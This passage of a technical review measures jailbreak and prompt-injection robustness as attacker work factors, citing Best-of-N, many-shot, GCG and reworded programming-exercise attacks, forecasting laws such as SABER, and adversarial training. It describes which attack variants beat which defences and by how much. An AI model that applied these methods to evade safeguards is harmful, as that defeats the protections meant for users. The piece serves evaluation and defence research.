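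### One success or a reliable one

The attack curve counts a request as broken after one success. To test whether successful text inputs would work again, Hughes and colleagues sent each one another 100 times. These inputs produced a harmful answer 46% of the time on average on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Setting the temperature to zero raised these averages only slightly, but it split the inputs into those that nearly always worked and those that nearly always failed.

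Whether this matters depends on the attacker. Someone who wants one set of instructions needs only one success. An attacker who wants to sell a working jailbreak, or use it for a long series of questions, needs an input that keeps working, and will need more attempts to find one than the curve indicates.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (May 2026) tried to make the success rate reflect reliability. They ran four attacks, including Best-of-N and PAIR, on five open-weight models and counted a jailbreak only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts in a row. This lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. PAIR's success rate, for instance, fell from 96% to 80%.

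The drop came from the judge rather than from unreliable jailbreaks. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, which made its verdicts consistent, the drop disappeared. The lost successes were borderline cases that the judge had scored inconsistently. Their evaluation set had only ten requests, so the percentages are rough.

The paper's other experiment is more useful for a work factor. It used a stricter attack, which accepted an input only after ten harmful verdicts in a row during the search. The share of inputs that later passed the ten-verdict test rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. An attacker can evidently make success more reliable, but the extra checks use up attempts. Anyone reporting a work factor should therefore say whether it measures the effort needed for one success or for a repeatable one.

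### Attempts that are not really different

Counting attempts only makes sense if each one gives the attacker a new chance. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that their own test had failed to meet this condition without their noticing. They had sent the same fixed text 100 times to a model running at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, so the 100 attempts amounted to one, although every stored answer was genuine. They reran the whole experiment at a higher temperature and now recommend checking for this problem by dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of attempts. A ratio near 1 is reassuring, but a low ratio may indicate the same fault or only that a filter returned its standard refusal each time.

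The repaired experiment, published in July, compared several ways of using 100 attempts per request against Llama-3.1-8B. One set of runs had no defence. Another used SAGE, which instructs the model to assess each request before answering it, and a third used Llama Guard, a separate model that screens requests and blocks those it considers harmful. The table shows how many of 100 requests each method succeeded on.

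| What the attacker sent 100 times | No defence | SAGE | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original request | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Random character changes (Best-of-N) | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| The request as a programming exercise, always the same text | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| The programming exercise, reworded each time | 99 | 74 | 57 |

Every entry represents the same number of attempts, but against SAGE, 100 attempts broke 3 requests in one row and 67 in the next. An attempt is therefore a much less uniform unit than a trial encryption.

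The pattern follows from how the two defences work. Llama Guard always gives the same verdict on the same text, so resending a text tests the filter only once. Each rewording is a new test, and rewording raised the number of broken requests from 13 to 57. Under SAGE, the model assesses the request and answers it in one generated text, so each repeat resamples both the safety decision and the answer. When Zhang and colleagues removed that randomness in a separate run, the number of requests broken under SAGE fell from 59 to 16. Without any defence, it fell only from 96 to 83.

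They recommend screening requests in a separate step that always gives the same verdict for the same request. They didn't measure how much this would delay responses or how often it would wrongly refuse requests. The reworded exercise still broke 57 requests with such a filter in place.

Their results also show how an average can hide differences between requests. On another model, Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of attempts and Llama Guard stopped 95.6%. After 100 attempts per request, however, SAGE had failed at least once on 12 requests and Llama Guard on 10. Llama Guard let through far more attempts, but they were concentrated on a few requests.

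All these counts include answers of little practical use. When Zhang and colleagues counted only answers with operationally useful details, the number of requests broken under SAGE fell from 67 to 24. Hughes and colleagues were also lenient, accepting any information relevant to the request, even if it was incomplete. A stricter definition of success would lower every point on their curves and raise every work factor.

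### Combining attacks

The work factors above apply to Best-of-N used alone. Hughes and colleagues also combined it with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the start of the message with a long series of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet the examples alone broke only 6.3% of the list. Adding them to Best-of-N cut the attempts needed for a 74% success rate from 6,000 to 218, a 28-fold reduction. (The paper's introduction gives 274 instead of 218, but that would be a 22-fold reduction.)

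In cipher terms, the combination removed almost five bits. It also shows that treating an extrapolation as a safety margin is dangerous. The combined attack reached 89% success within 6,000 attempts, whereas Best-of-N alone would need more than 150,000 by the two-point formula.

Counting attempts exaggerates the saving, though. Each message now carried 100 examples, so it took more computation to process. The researchers also had to collect those examples by running Best-of-N on a different set of requests. The figure of 218 leaves out this preparation, which an attacker does once and reuses, like the precomputation for shared primes in the Logjam attack.

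A small change in setup can greatly affect an attack's success rate. Best-of-N succeeded on only 5% of requests to Cygnet, a commercial model with several added defences. After Hughes and colleagues changed the standing instructions sent with each request, the success rate rose to 67% with the same limit of 6,000 attempts.

### Attempt counts in system cards

Some AI companies publish a system card with each new model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's cards now include success rates by number of attempts, but these figures are for prompt injection, not jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or file that a model will read while working for a user, who has asked for nothing harmful and may be the victim. A model could resist these attacks well and still be easy to jailbreak, or the reverse.

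The figures show the same steep rise with repeated attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong injections against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. VentureBeat reported that the success rate against its successor, Opus 4.6, rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th when the model operated a computer through its screen. In a mid-2026 comparison of four companies, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic showed how success grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no injection results.

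Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports much lower rates on a newer benchmark. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. These rates depend heavily on which attacks the benchmark includes. In July, Anthropic reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for another model, Opus 5. In September it reported 4.8%, after the benchmark had grown from 1,130 attacks to 1,804. The safeguards switched on during the test had also changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

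A second test used Shade, an automated attacker that had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios it was tested on. With 200 attempts per scenario, it succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 9.26% of attempts and broke 31 scenarios at least once. A version given the same number of attempts but longer and more varied training beforehand succeeded in 56.87% of attempts and broke 38 scenarios. All of the stronger version's successes came through Opus 4.8, an older model that answers in place of Fable 5.1 when a safety filter intervenes, so the 56.87% rate describes the product as a whole rather than the new model.

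Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive, because real attackers don't usually know the exact system they will face, and each repeated attempt makes detection more likely. Repeated jailbreak attempts also make detection more likely. If a company bans accounts after a few suspicious messages, 10,000 attempts will cost an attacker much more than the price of the messages.

For requests that are harmful in themselves, the September card mostly gives averages. In one test, Anthropic sent 61 malicious requests to its coding agent ten times each and reported a refusal rate of 90.3%, which leaves about 59 compliant answers out of 610. Those answers could have come from as few as six requests or as many as 59, so the share of requests broken within ten attempts could be anywhere from 10% to 97%.

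## Predicting the attempts needed for a target success rate

Few testers can run 10,000 attempts on every request, so several groups have tried running about 100 per request and calculating the rest of the attack curve from the results. The calculation depends on why the curve rises so slowly, which is mainly because some requests are far harder to break than others.

### Why the curve flattens

If every attempt on a request has the same independent chance θ of success, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − θ)^N, which decays exponentially as N grows. If θ is 1%, that chance is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

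A list of requests with different values of θ behaves differently from a list where every request has the same θ. In an invented example, every request on List A has a θ of 2.8%. List B has four groups of equal size, with θ at 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, which also average about 2.8%.

| Attempts allowed per request | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A: share broken | 2.8% | 25% | 94% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
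| List B: share broken | 2.8% | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |

The work factor W(90%) is 82 attempts for List A and about 9,200 for List B, although a test with one attempt per request could not distinguish the two lists. The easy requests on List B succeed early, and those left after N attempts mostly have θ below about 1/N. The rest of the curve therefore depends on how many very hard requests the list contains.

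Key search on a cipher doesn't have this complication because all keys are about equally hard to find, so averaging over them doesn't change the shape of the curve.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this explanation against the Best-of-N data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. For each of the 159 requests, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average of that chance over all requests fell as a power law, shrinking by a constant factor each time the number of attempts grew tenfold.

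They also proved that, under mild technical conditions, the unbroken share falls as N^(−b) for large N if and only if the density of θ near zero is proportional to θ^(b−1). When b is below 1, that density grows without limit as θ approaches zero, so very hard requests are common. Llama 3 8B was an exception in the Best-of-N data, because its curve rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack broke every request on that model within the budget, so no group of very hard requests slowed the curve.

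They suspect that power laws appear so often partly because people design benchmarks to have a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers are more likely to pursue a striking pattern. If so, the exponent depends on the list of requests as well as the model, and a new list could change it.

### From a hundred attempts to a work factor

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this explanation into a forecasting method called SABER. The method assumes that θ varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(β−1). A smaller α means that more requests are very hard, with θ close to zero.

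Averaging (1 − θ)^N over this distribution gives the share of requests still unbroken:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^{N}\,\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}\,d\theta = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

Here B(α, β) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. For large N, the last fraction is close to N^(−α), so

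$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

To use this, a tester makes n attempts on each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The tester also has a direct measurement of ASR@n. Dividing the formula for N attempts by the formula for n attempts removes the constant in front:

$$\frac{1-\text{ASR@}N}{1-\text{ASR@}n} \approx \left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

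Setting ASR@N equal to the target τ and solving for N gives the predicted number of attempts:

$$N_\tau = n\left(\frac{1-\text{ASR@}n}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

N_τ is a forecast of the work factor W(τ), measured in attempts. Feng and colleagues propose reporting it as a robustness score called Budget@τ.

Suppose an attack has broken 90% of requests after 200 attempts, and the target is 95%. The attacker has to halve the unbroken share, from 10% to 5%. This takes 200 × 2² = 800 attempts in total if α is 0.5, and 200 × 2⁴ = 3,200 if α is 0.25.

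A smaller α means a larger budget, because 1/α is the exponent in the formula. This is what one would expect if more of the requests are very hard. The paper's commentary wrongly describes a small α as a sign that risk grows quickly, so that a high target may need only a modest budget.

The measurements agree with the formula. One attack, ADV-LLM, uses a model trained to write strings that make a target model comply. Against GPT-4.1-mini, it had a higher success rate on the first attempt than random text changes, but its fitted α was 0.16, lower than the 0.37 for random changes. Random changes were ahead by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

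When the success rate is close to 100%, this law is nearly the same as the power law that Hughes and colleagues fitted to their Best-of-N curves, with α in place of b. The two differ at lower success rates. With the two points used earlier for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, the power law gives about 220,000 attempts for a 90% success rate, and the SABER formula gives about 400,000. For a 99% success rate, the power law gives one billion attempts and the SABER formula gives 18 billion.

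### Testing the forecasts

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench requests, using all twelve combinations of three attacks, two target models and two automated judges. The attacks were random text changes, ADV-LLM and Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to rewrite requests. The targets were GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true curve, then used SABER to predict ASR@1,000 from a random 100 of those attempts.

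The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that treats each request's observed success rate as its exact θ. Under that method, a request with no successes in 100 attempts counts as unbreakable. SABER avoids this by using the whole list to estimate how many such requests have a small but positive θ.

The Beta distribution itself fitted less reliably. In the paper's statistical test, nine of the twelve combinations were compatible with it, one was marginal and two failed. Feng and colleagues attribute the failures to an excess of requests that almost always or almost never succeed. The forecasts for the combinations that failed were still fairly accurate.

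In nine of the twelve combinations, the predicted success rate was too low, which makes a model look harder to break than it is. The worst case was random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini with a language-model judge, where the method predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. This six-point error corresponds to a much larger error in the number of attempts. With the α of 0.31 reported for this combination, the formula would predict that reaching 88.6% takes about 3,900 attempts, nearly four times the 1,000 the attack needed.

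Feng and colleagues also tested N_τ directly, using 200 attempts per request to predict how many it would take to reach 95%.

| Attack and target | Actual attempts for 95% | Predicted | Fitted α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text changes, Llama-3.1-8B | 484 | 466 | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama-3.1-8B | 320 | 382 | 0.64 |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini | 223 | 197 | 0.72 |

These errors of 4% to 19% are small, but the test was easy because the number of attempts actually needed was only 1.1 to 2.4 times the 200 already made, and all three values of α were fairly high. ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini would have been a much harder test. With 75% of requests broken after 1,000 attempts and α at 0.16, the formula gives about 22 million attempts for 95%. Rounding α to two decimal places could put that figure anywhere from 17 to 31 million, and the experiment stopped at 10,000 attempts, too few to check the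 prediction.

### Small errors in α, large errors in attempts

The attack curve is nearly flat at high success rates, so a small error in the predicted success rate causes a large error in the work factor, the number of attempts needed to reach a target rate. The next table uses the earlier example, in which 90% of requests are broken after 200 attempts, and varies α slightly.

| α | Predicted ASR@3,200 | Attempts for 95% | Attempts for 99% |
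|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 94.3% | 6,400 | 20 million |
| 0.25 | 95.0% | 3,200 | 2 million |
| 0.30 | 95.6% | 2,000 | 430,000 |

Across this range, the predicted success rate changes by 1.3 points, while the attempts needed for 95% change by a factor of three and those for 99% by a factor of 46, which is more than five bits in cipher terms. A small average error in ASR@1,000, such as 1.66 points, therefore does not imply an accurate estimate of N_τ.

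ASR@n is also uncertain. If the 159 requests are treated as a sample from a wider class of harmful requests, a measured rate of 90% has a standard error of about 2.4 points. With α held at 0.25, reaching the 95% target would take 6,600 attempts if the rate after 200 attempts were 88%, and 1,300 if it were 92%. The simple confidence interval that Feng and colleagues give for their forecasts includes the uncertainty in α but treats ASR@n as exact, so it is too narrow for this purpose.

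A larger problem is that some requests may never break. A Beta distribution gives no weight to θ being exactly zero, so SABER in its basic form predicts that every request breaks eventually. A fixed filter may block some requests every time. Feng and colleagues describe an extension for this case, in which a share π of requests is unbreakable and the basic law applies to the rest. If c stands for the constant in front of N^(−α), the unbroken share becomes

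$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx \pi + (1-\pi)\,c\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Keeping ASR@200 at 90% and α at 0.25, the attempts needed for 95% would be:

| Unbreakable share π | 0% | 2% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts for 95% | 3,200 | 10,000 | 260,000 | never |

A couple of hundred attempts per request can't show which column applies, because a request with θ at one in a million will almost always give the same censored result as one with θ at zero.

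### Where to spend the test budget

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses a Beta distribution to forecast success rates after many attempts, for mathematics and coding problems as well as jailbreaks. It compares this method with the common practice of fitting a straight line to the measured success rates on logarithmic scales and extending it. The straight line predicted poorly when few attempts had been sampled, and it often gave success rates above 100%.

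Part of the trouble is that fitting the line treats the success rates at 10, 20 and 50 attempts as separate, equally reliable measurements, although the tester calculated all of them from the same answers and some are much noisier than others.

Predictions can also fail when the measurements are perfect, because the unbroken share may be the sum of two power laws, one of which is too small to notice at first. Suppose the share after N attempts is 0.99 × N^(−0.5) + 0.01 × N^(−0.1). At 100 attempts the first term makes up 94% of the total, and a tester who fitted only that term would predict that a 99.9% success rate takes about a million attempts. It actually takes more than ten billion, because the second term falls so slowly. No method can reliably correct for very hard requests that have had no visible effect on the data.

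Kazdan and colleagues make most of their attempts on the hardest requests, because learning whether an easy request succeeds 25% or 75% of the time would barely change the prediction for 1,000 attempts. Their program makes its next attempt on the request with the fewest successes so far and breaks ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts. In simulations, this did much better than dividing attempts equally when a list had many easy requests and a few very hard ones. On the real data, they could not separate its benefit from that of the improved fitting method.

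Feng and colleagues studied a different choice, between testing more requests and making more attempts on each. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, the most precise estimate of α came from about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. Lists of jailbreak requests are usually much shorter. HarmBench, as they used it, has only 159, so improving the forecast requires writing more requests, which takes human effort.

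Both methods assume that attempts are independent and have a fixed chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that learn from earlier refusals, such as PAIR. An attacker who improves with practice may need far fewer attempts than N_τ, and the data from random variation would not show this.

### Two rival laws

Two other studies from 2026 dispute that the curve follows a power law with a fixed exponent. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong attack changes the form of the law. Without an attack string, they found that the unbroken share fell roughly as a power law. When they added a string found by GCG or a similar method, it fell faster on weaker models, according to

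$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx C\,N^{-\nu}\,e^{-\mu N}$$

(They call the added string a prompt injection, but here the attacker adds it to the attacker's own harmful request, so it is a jailbreak in the usual sense.)

The new factor e^(−μN) comes from an assumption about the hardest requests. A power law needs requests with θ arbitrarily close to zero, but Halder and colleagues assume that under a strong enough attack, even the hardest request succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−μ) per attempt, which is about μ when μ is small. Once N is well above 1/μ, the exponential factor dominates and the remaining requests soon succeed.

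Halder and colleagues saw this on Llama-3.2-3B. On a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, the curve stayed close to a power law even under attack. They conclude that the form of the law depends on the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training. If that holds generally, N_τ could fall sharply with a stronger attack, which would change both the exponent and the kind of curve.

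Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, proposes a different model with no fixed exponent. Borrowing from the physics of glass, it treats each request as having a barrier that an attempt must cross by chance. The barrier's height is −ln θ, and heights are normally distributed across requests, so θ is log-normal. A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution with the same middle, so the attack curve keeps speeding up relative to a power law, though it never becomes exponential.

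To test this, Biroli ran 10,000 altered versions of each of 400 requests on two small Qwen2.5 models and measured the local exponent, the exponent a power law would need to match the curve near a given N. SABER predicts that this exponent levels off. These are the results for the 7B model, scored by two automated judges.

| Attempts (N) | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
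| Local exponent, Granite judge | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Local exponent, HarmBench judge | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Biroli's law, fitted to HarmBench labels | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

The exponent was still rising at 3,000 attempts. Biroli fitted three laws to the first 100 attempts and used them to predict the unbroken share at up to 10,000 attempts. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 0.30 is a factor of two. Across two models and three judging methods, the average error was 0.02 to 0.09 for Biroli's law, 0.10 to 0.29 for SABER's Beta distribution, and 0.15 to 1.30 for a simple power law. These errors are larger when converted into attempts because the curve is so flat. For the 7B model with the HarmBench judge, SABER's error of 0.235 corresponds to roughly a factor of three in N_τ.

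Other evidence also suggests that the exponent rises with the number of attempts. SABER's forecasts in its own test were usually too low, which a rising exponent would cause, though Feng and colleagues don't explain the bias. In the Best-of-N figures for commercial models, the local exponent rises between the intervals 250 to 1,000 attempts and 1,000 to 10,000 attempts, from 0.34 to 0.36 for GPT-4o, from 0.21 to 0.23 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0.11 to 0.15 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These small increases don't show that the log-normal form is the right one.

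Biroli's experiments cover only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most runs added random noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, which only a white-box attacker can do. A check that instead changed characters in the request, on one model and with up to 100 versions per request, supported the general form of the law but gave different constants.

### Is the crossover real?

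Like Halder and colleagues, Biroli found that the share of unbroken requests decays exponentially at high N, but Biroli attributes this to the list of requests being finite. Once the attack has broken nearly all 400 requests, the average follows the hardest one, and the chance that any single request remains unbroken always decays exponentially. On the smaller Qwen model, scored by the Granite judge, the exponential decay began at about 100 attempts.

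If the explanation is right, a longer list should delay the crossover, because it will usually contain a harder request. Biroli found this pattern in random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset followed the general law until its own hardest request dominated, and larger subsets departed from the law later.

The judge's false alarms can produce the same effect. If the judge wrongly flags a fixed share f of harmless answers, the measured curve is multiplied by about e^(−fN), however safe the model is. This factor has the same form as the term Halder and colleagues added, with f in place of μ.

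In a blind check of 500 answers from Biroli's data, only 14% of those flagged by the Granite judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench judge. Of the 97 answers to the 20 hardest requests that Granite alone had flagged, a person judged only 2 harmful. The apparent crossover at 100 attempts therefore came largely from false alarms on requests the model was still refusing. When Biroli counted only answers that both judges flagged, about 40 of the 400 requests on each Qwen model remained unbroken after 10,000 attempts, so W(95%) was censored.

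This error can occur even in a short test. In the repetition experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, W(95%) was at most 100 attempts when scored with the keyword rule, but censored when scored with the language-model judge.

Halder and colleagues may still be right, since they used different models, attack strings found by optimisation, and a different judge, Mistral-7B. A strong attack may well be able to break a weak model on every request. But the curve alone can't show that this happened, because a short list of requests or an unreliable judge could produce the same curve.

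### What each law implies for N_τ

The choice of law has little effect on predictions for the next few hundred attempts but a large effect after that. All three curves in the table below pass through 90% at 200 attempts with a local exponent of 0.25, so they would be hard to tell apart using only measurements near that point.

| Law | Attempts for 95% | Attempts for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| SABER, fixed exponent | 3,200 | 2 million |
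| Biroli, rising exponent | about 2,600 | about 300,000 |
| Halder and colleagues, with μ = 0.001 | about 820 | about 2,400 |

The last row depends on μ. If the hardest request succeeded once in 10,000 attempts rather than once in 1,000, the figures would be about 1,900 and 13,500. Both alternative laws give a smaller work factor than SABER, so if either were right, a developer who relied on a fixed exponent would overstate the model's strength. If some requests were unbreakable, the developer would instead understate it.

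A tester needs to measure the local exponent at widely spaced points, such as 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 attempts, to tell a fixed exponent from a rising one. Over that range, the local exponent would level off if the underlying exponent were fixed and keep rising if the distribution were log-normal. The measurement has to stop before a few requests dominate the average. With 159 requests, each accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the success rate, so a figure for W(99%) describes the one or two hardest requests.

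Testing the crossover requires a much longer list, ideally thousands of requests of the same kind, attacked with the optimised strings that Halder and colleagues used. As the list grows, the crossover should stay near 1/μ attempts if it reflects a real minimum chance of success, and move to higher N if it comes from the length of the list. Because a judge's false alarms would also keep the crossover in place, people would have to read the flagged answers. They could concentrate on the few hardest requests, since the result depends on those.

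## Attacker computation against defender computation

Each attack curve so far describes a model that stays fixed while the attacker uses more computation. The defender can also use more, by training the model against attacks or letting it reason longer before it answers. A tester therefore has to measure how quickly the attacker's work factor rises with the defender's computation.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured attacker and defender computation in the same unit, floating-point operations (FLOP), which are the single arithmetic steps a computer carries out.

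### Training a model against attacks

Howe and colleagues used two families of open-weight models: Pythia, from 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, up to 14 billion. For most tests they turned the models into classifiers that choose between two labels. The six classification tasks were whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, which of two chatbot replies is more helpful, which is more harmless, whether two passwords match, and which of two words is longer. An attack succeeded if the model labelled an input correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards. These tasks needed no judge because the correct labels were known. In a seventh task, Qwen2.5 chat models received harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

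All three attacks add a short string to the input. RandomToken adds ten random tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) and draws ten new ones if they fail. GCG optimises a ten-token string over a number of steps. BEAST builds a 25-token string one token at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step.

Making a model larger was an unreliable defence. On the film review task, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, which is about 1,500 times bigger. But on the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and size made no clear difference on the word length task.

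Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, Howe and colleagues ran GCG against the current model to produce 200 attacked inputs and added them to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 correctly labeled examples, some from the pool and some unaltered. After five rounds, the attack success rate (ASR) on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. The paper's earlier version, *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (2024), reports a fall from 95% to 2% using less than 2% as much computation as pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from general text.

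### Curves of constant success

The central plot shows how much computation an attacker needs to keep the success rate at 2% as the defender trains longer. Each point comes from one version of a model, saved after a round of adversarial training.

1. Add up the computation spent on adversarial training so far, including the cost of generating the attacked inputs.
2. Attack that version with GCG and find the computation per input at which 2% of the attacks have succeeded. This is the work factor W(2%).
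3. Divide both figures by the computation used to pretrain the model, so that models of different sizes can share a plot.
4. Put the defender's share on the horizontal axis and the attacker's on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales.

Joining the points for one model gives a curve of constant success. Above the curve, the attacker succeeds more than 2% of the time, and below it less. If the curve is roughly straight with slope s, and D stands for the defender's computation, then

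$$W(2\%) \approx k\,D^{\,s}$$

where k is a constant for that model. Doubling D multiplies the attacker's work by 2^s. At a slope of 1, the attacker has to double as well, and the two sides keep pace. At a slope below 1, the attacker can hold the success rate at 2% with less than double the computation, so if both sides double, the success rate rises.

Howe and colleagues report that the slope was below 1 for every model size in the plot, but don't give the numbers. The slopes in this table are examples.

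| Slope | Attacker's increase when the defender doubles | Attacker's increase when the defender spends 1,000 times more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.8 | 1.74 times | about 250 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | about 32 times |

With a slope of 0.8, if both sides double their computation, the attacker has about 15% more than is needed for a 2% success rate. This advantage compounds, so if both sides use 1,000 times more computation, the attacker has about four times what is needed.

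For comparison, moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit AES key would give an average slope of about 260 on the same kind of plot, because the change makes the attacker's search much longer while adding only a little work for the user.

### The size of the gap

The slope shows which side gains when both use more computation, but not how much each uses. In the spam plot, adversarial training takes roughly 0.01% to 1% of pretraining computation, while an attack on one input takes about 0.000001% to 0.0001%. Adam Gleave, one of the paper's co-authors, said in a 2024 talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, that the defender has to use "orders of magnitude more compute" than the attacker.

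Pretraining the 6.7-billion-parameter Pythia model took about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. With round numbers from the middle of the ranges above, a defender uses 0.1% of that, or 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, and an attacker uses a ten-millionth of it, or 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP, per input, which is 10,000 times less than the defender. But the defender does the computation once, while the attacker repeats it for each new input. After 10,000 emails, the attacker would have used as much computation as the defender and, at a 2% success rate, got about 200 emails past the filter.

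Larger models shifted the curve in the defender's favour. When the defender uses the same share of pretraining computation on a larger model, the computation for defence grows in proportion to pretraining, but the computation needed for an attack grows faster. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more computation than defending it. That is a long extrapolation, because the nine models in the plot differ in size by a factor of nearly 900, yet the computation needed to attack them varies by only a factor of roughly 100, and the gap in the example above is a factor of 10,000.

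The conclusions also changed between versions of the paper. In 2024 Howe and colleagues plotted a 5% target instead of 2%, and found that attackers had the advantage on film reviews but the two sides were roughly level on spam for the smaller models. In his talk that October, Gleave said that model size did not change the balance much. In the 2025 version, attackers have the advantage at every size, but larger size helps the defender. The slope is close to 1 and sensitive to such choices, so it is weak evidence about which side will win in the long run.

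### What the 2% target measures

A target of 2% is far below the 50% or 90% used for jailbreaks elsewhere. Howe and colleagues had to choose a low one because, after adversarial training, even their strongest GCG runs succeeded less than 5% of the time. They tested on 500 inputs, so W(2%) depends on about the ten easiest. It could rise a great deal while the other 490 became no harder to attack, or stay the same while those 490 became much harder.

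Their attack curves allow a rough conversion to other targets. Over most of the range they measured, the odds of success followed a power law in the attacker's computation C:

$$\frac{S(C)}{1-S(C)} \approx b\,C^{\,a}$$

Here S(C) is the success rate, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Raising the success rate from 2% to 50% multiplies the odds by 49, so it multiplies the computation needed by 49^(1/a). That is a factor of 49 if a is 1 and about 2,400 if a is 0.5. Larger models often had a slightly smaller a, so their advantage over small models should be greater at a 50% target than at the 2% target plotted.

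### Limits of the experiment

The defence worked best against the attack used in training. It also worked well against BEAST, a weaker attack. Larger models kept most of their protection when the attacker inserted the string near the end of the input instead of at the very end, but no model was reliably protected when the string came at the beginning. Howe and colleagues found that the slope was even worse for the defender against unfamiliar attacks. A developer who quoted W(2%) for the original attack would overstate the work needed by an attacker who moved the string.

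Other choices may have made the defender look weaker than necessary. GCG is a slow way to generate training examples, and methods that alter the numbers inside the model take less computation. Companies also combine several defences, such as separate filters on requests and answers, but Howe and colleagues measured only one. Their attacks date from 2023 and early 2024, and their main results concern classifiers. These results have some direct use because a classifier can serve as a chatbot's filter, but the paper has no curve of constant success for a model that writes answers.

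They also had to correct their computation counts for attacks on the largest Pythia model, which were too low because a bug sometimes missed part of the work when an attack ran on several graphics processors at once. The same number of GCG steps should take about the same share of pretraining computation at any model size, so they scaled up these counts to match the share for the other models. The spam plot isn't affected because it stops at the next size down. For Qwen2.5 they had to estimate the pretraining computation, because the amount of training data for each size isn't public. An error in that estimate would move a whole curve diagonally without changing its slope.

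### Letting the model reason for longer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and a developer can let it write more of them. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether writing more steps makes attacks harder. They used the company's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and did not train them against any of the attacks.

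Unlike adversarial training, this extra reasoning uses the defender's computation on every answer. If one request in a million is an attack, doubling the reasoning also doubles the computation for the other 999,999. But those users usually get better answers, whereas many other defences make a model less useful. A developer can also reserve the longest reasoning for requests where a mistake would be serious.

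For each task, Zaremba and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning and the attacker's resources, and measured the success rate for each combination. They measured the attacker's resources by message length for many-shot jailbreaking, by number of attempts for an automated attacker that learned from its failures, and by number of training steps for a white-box attack.

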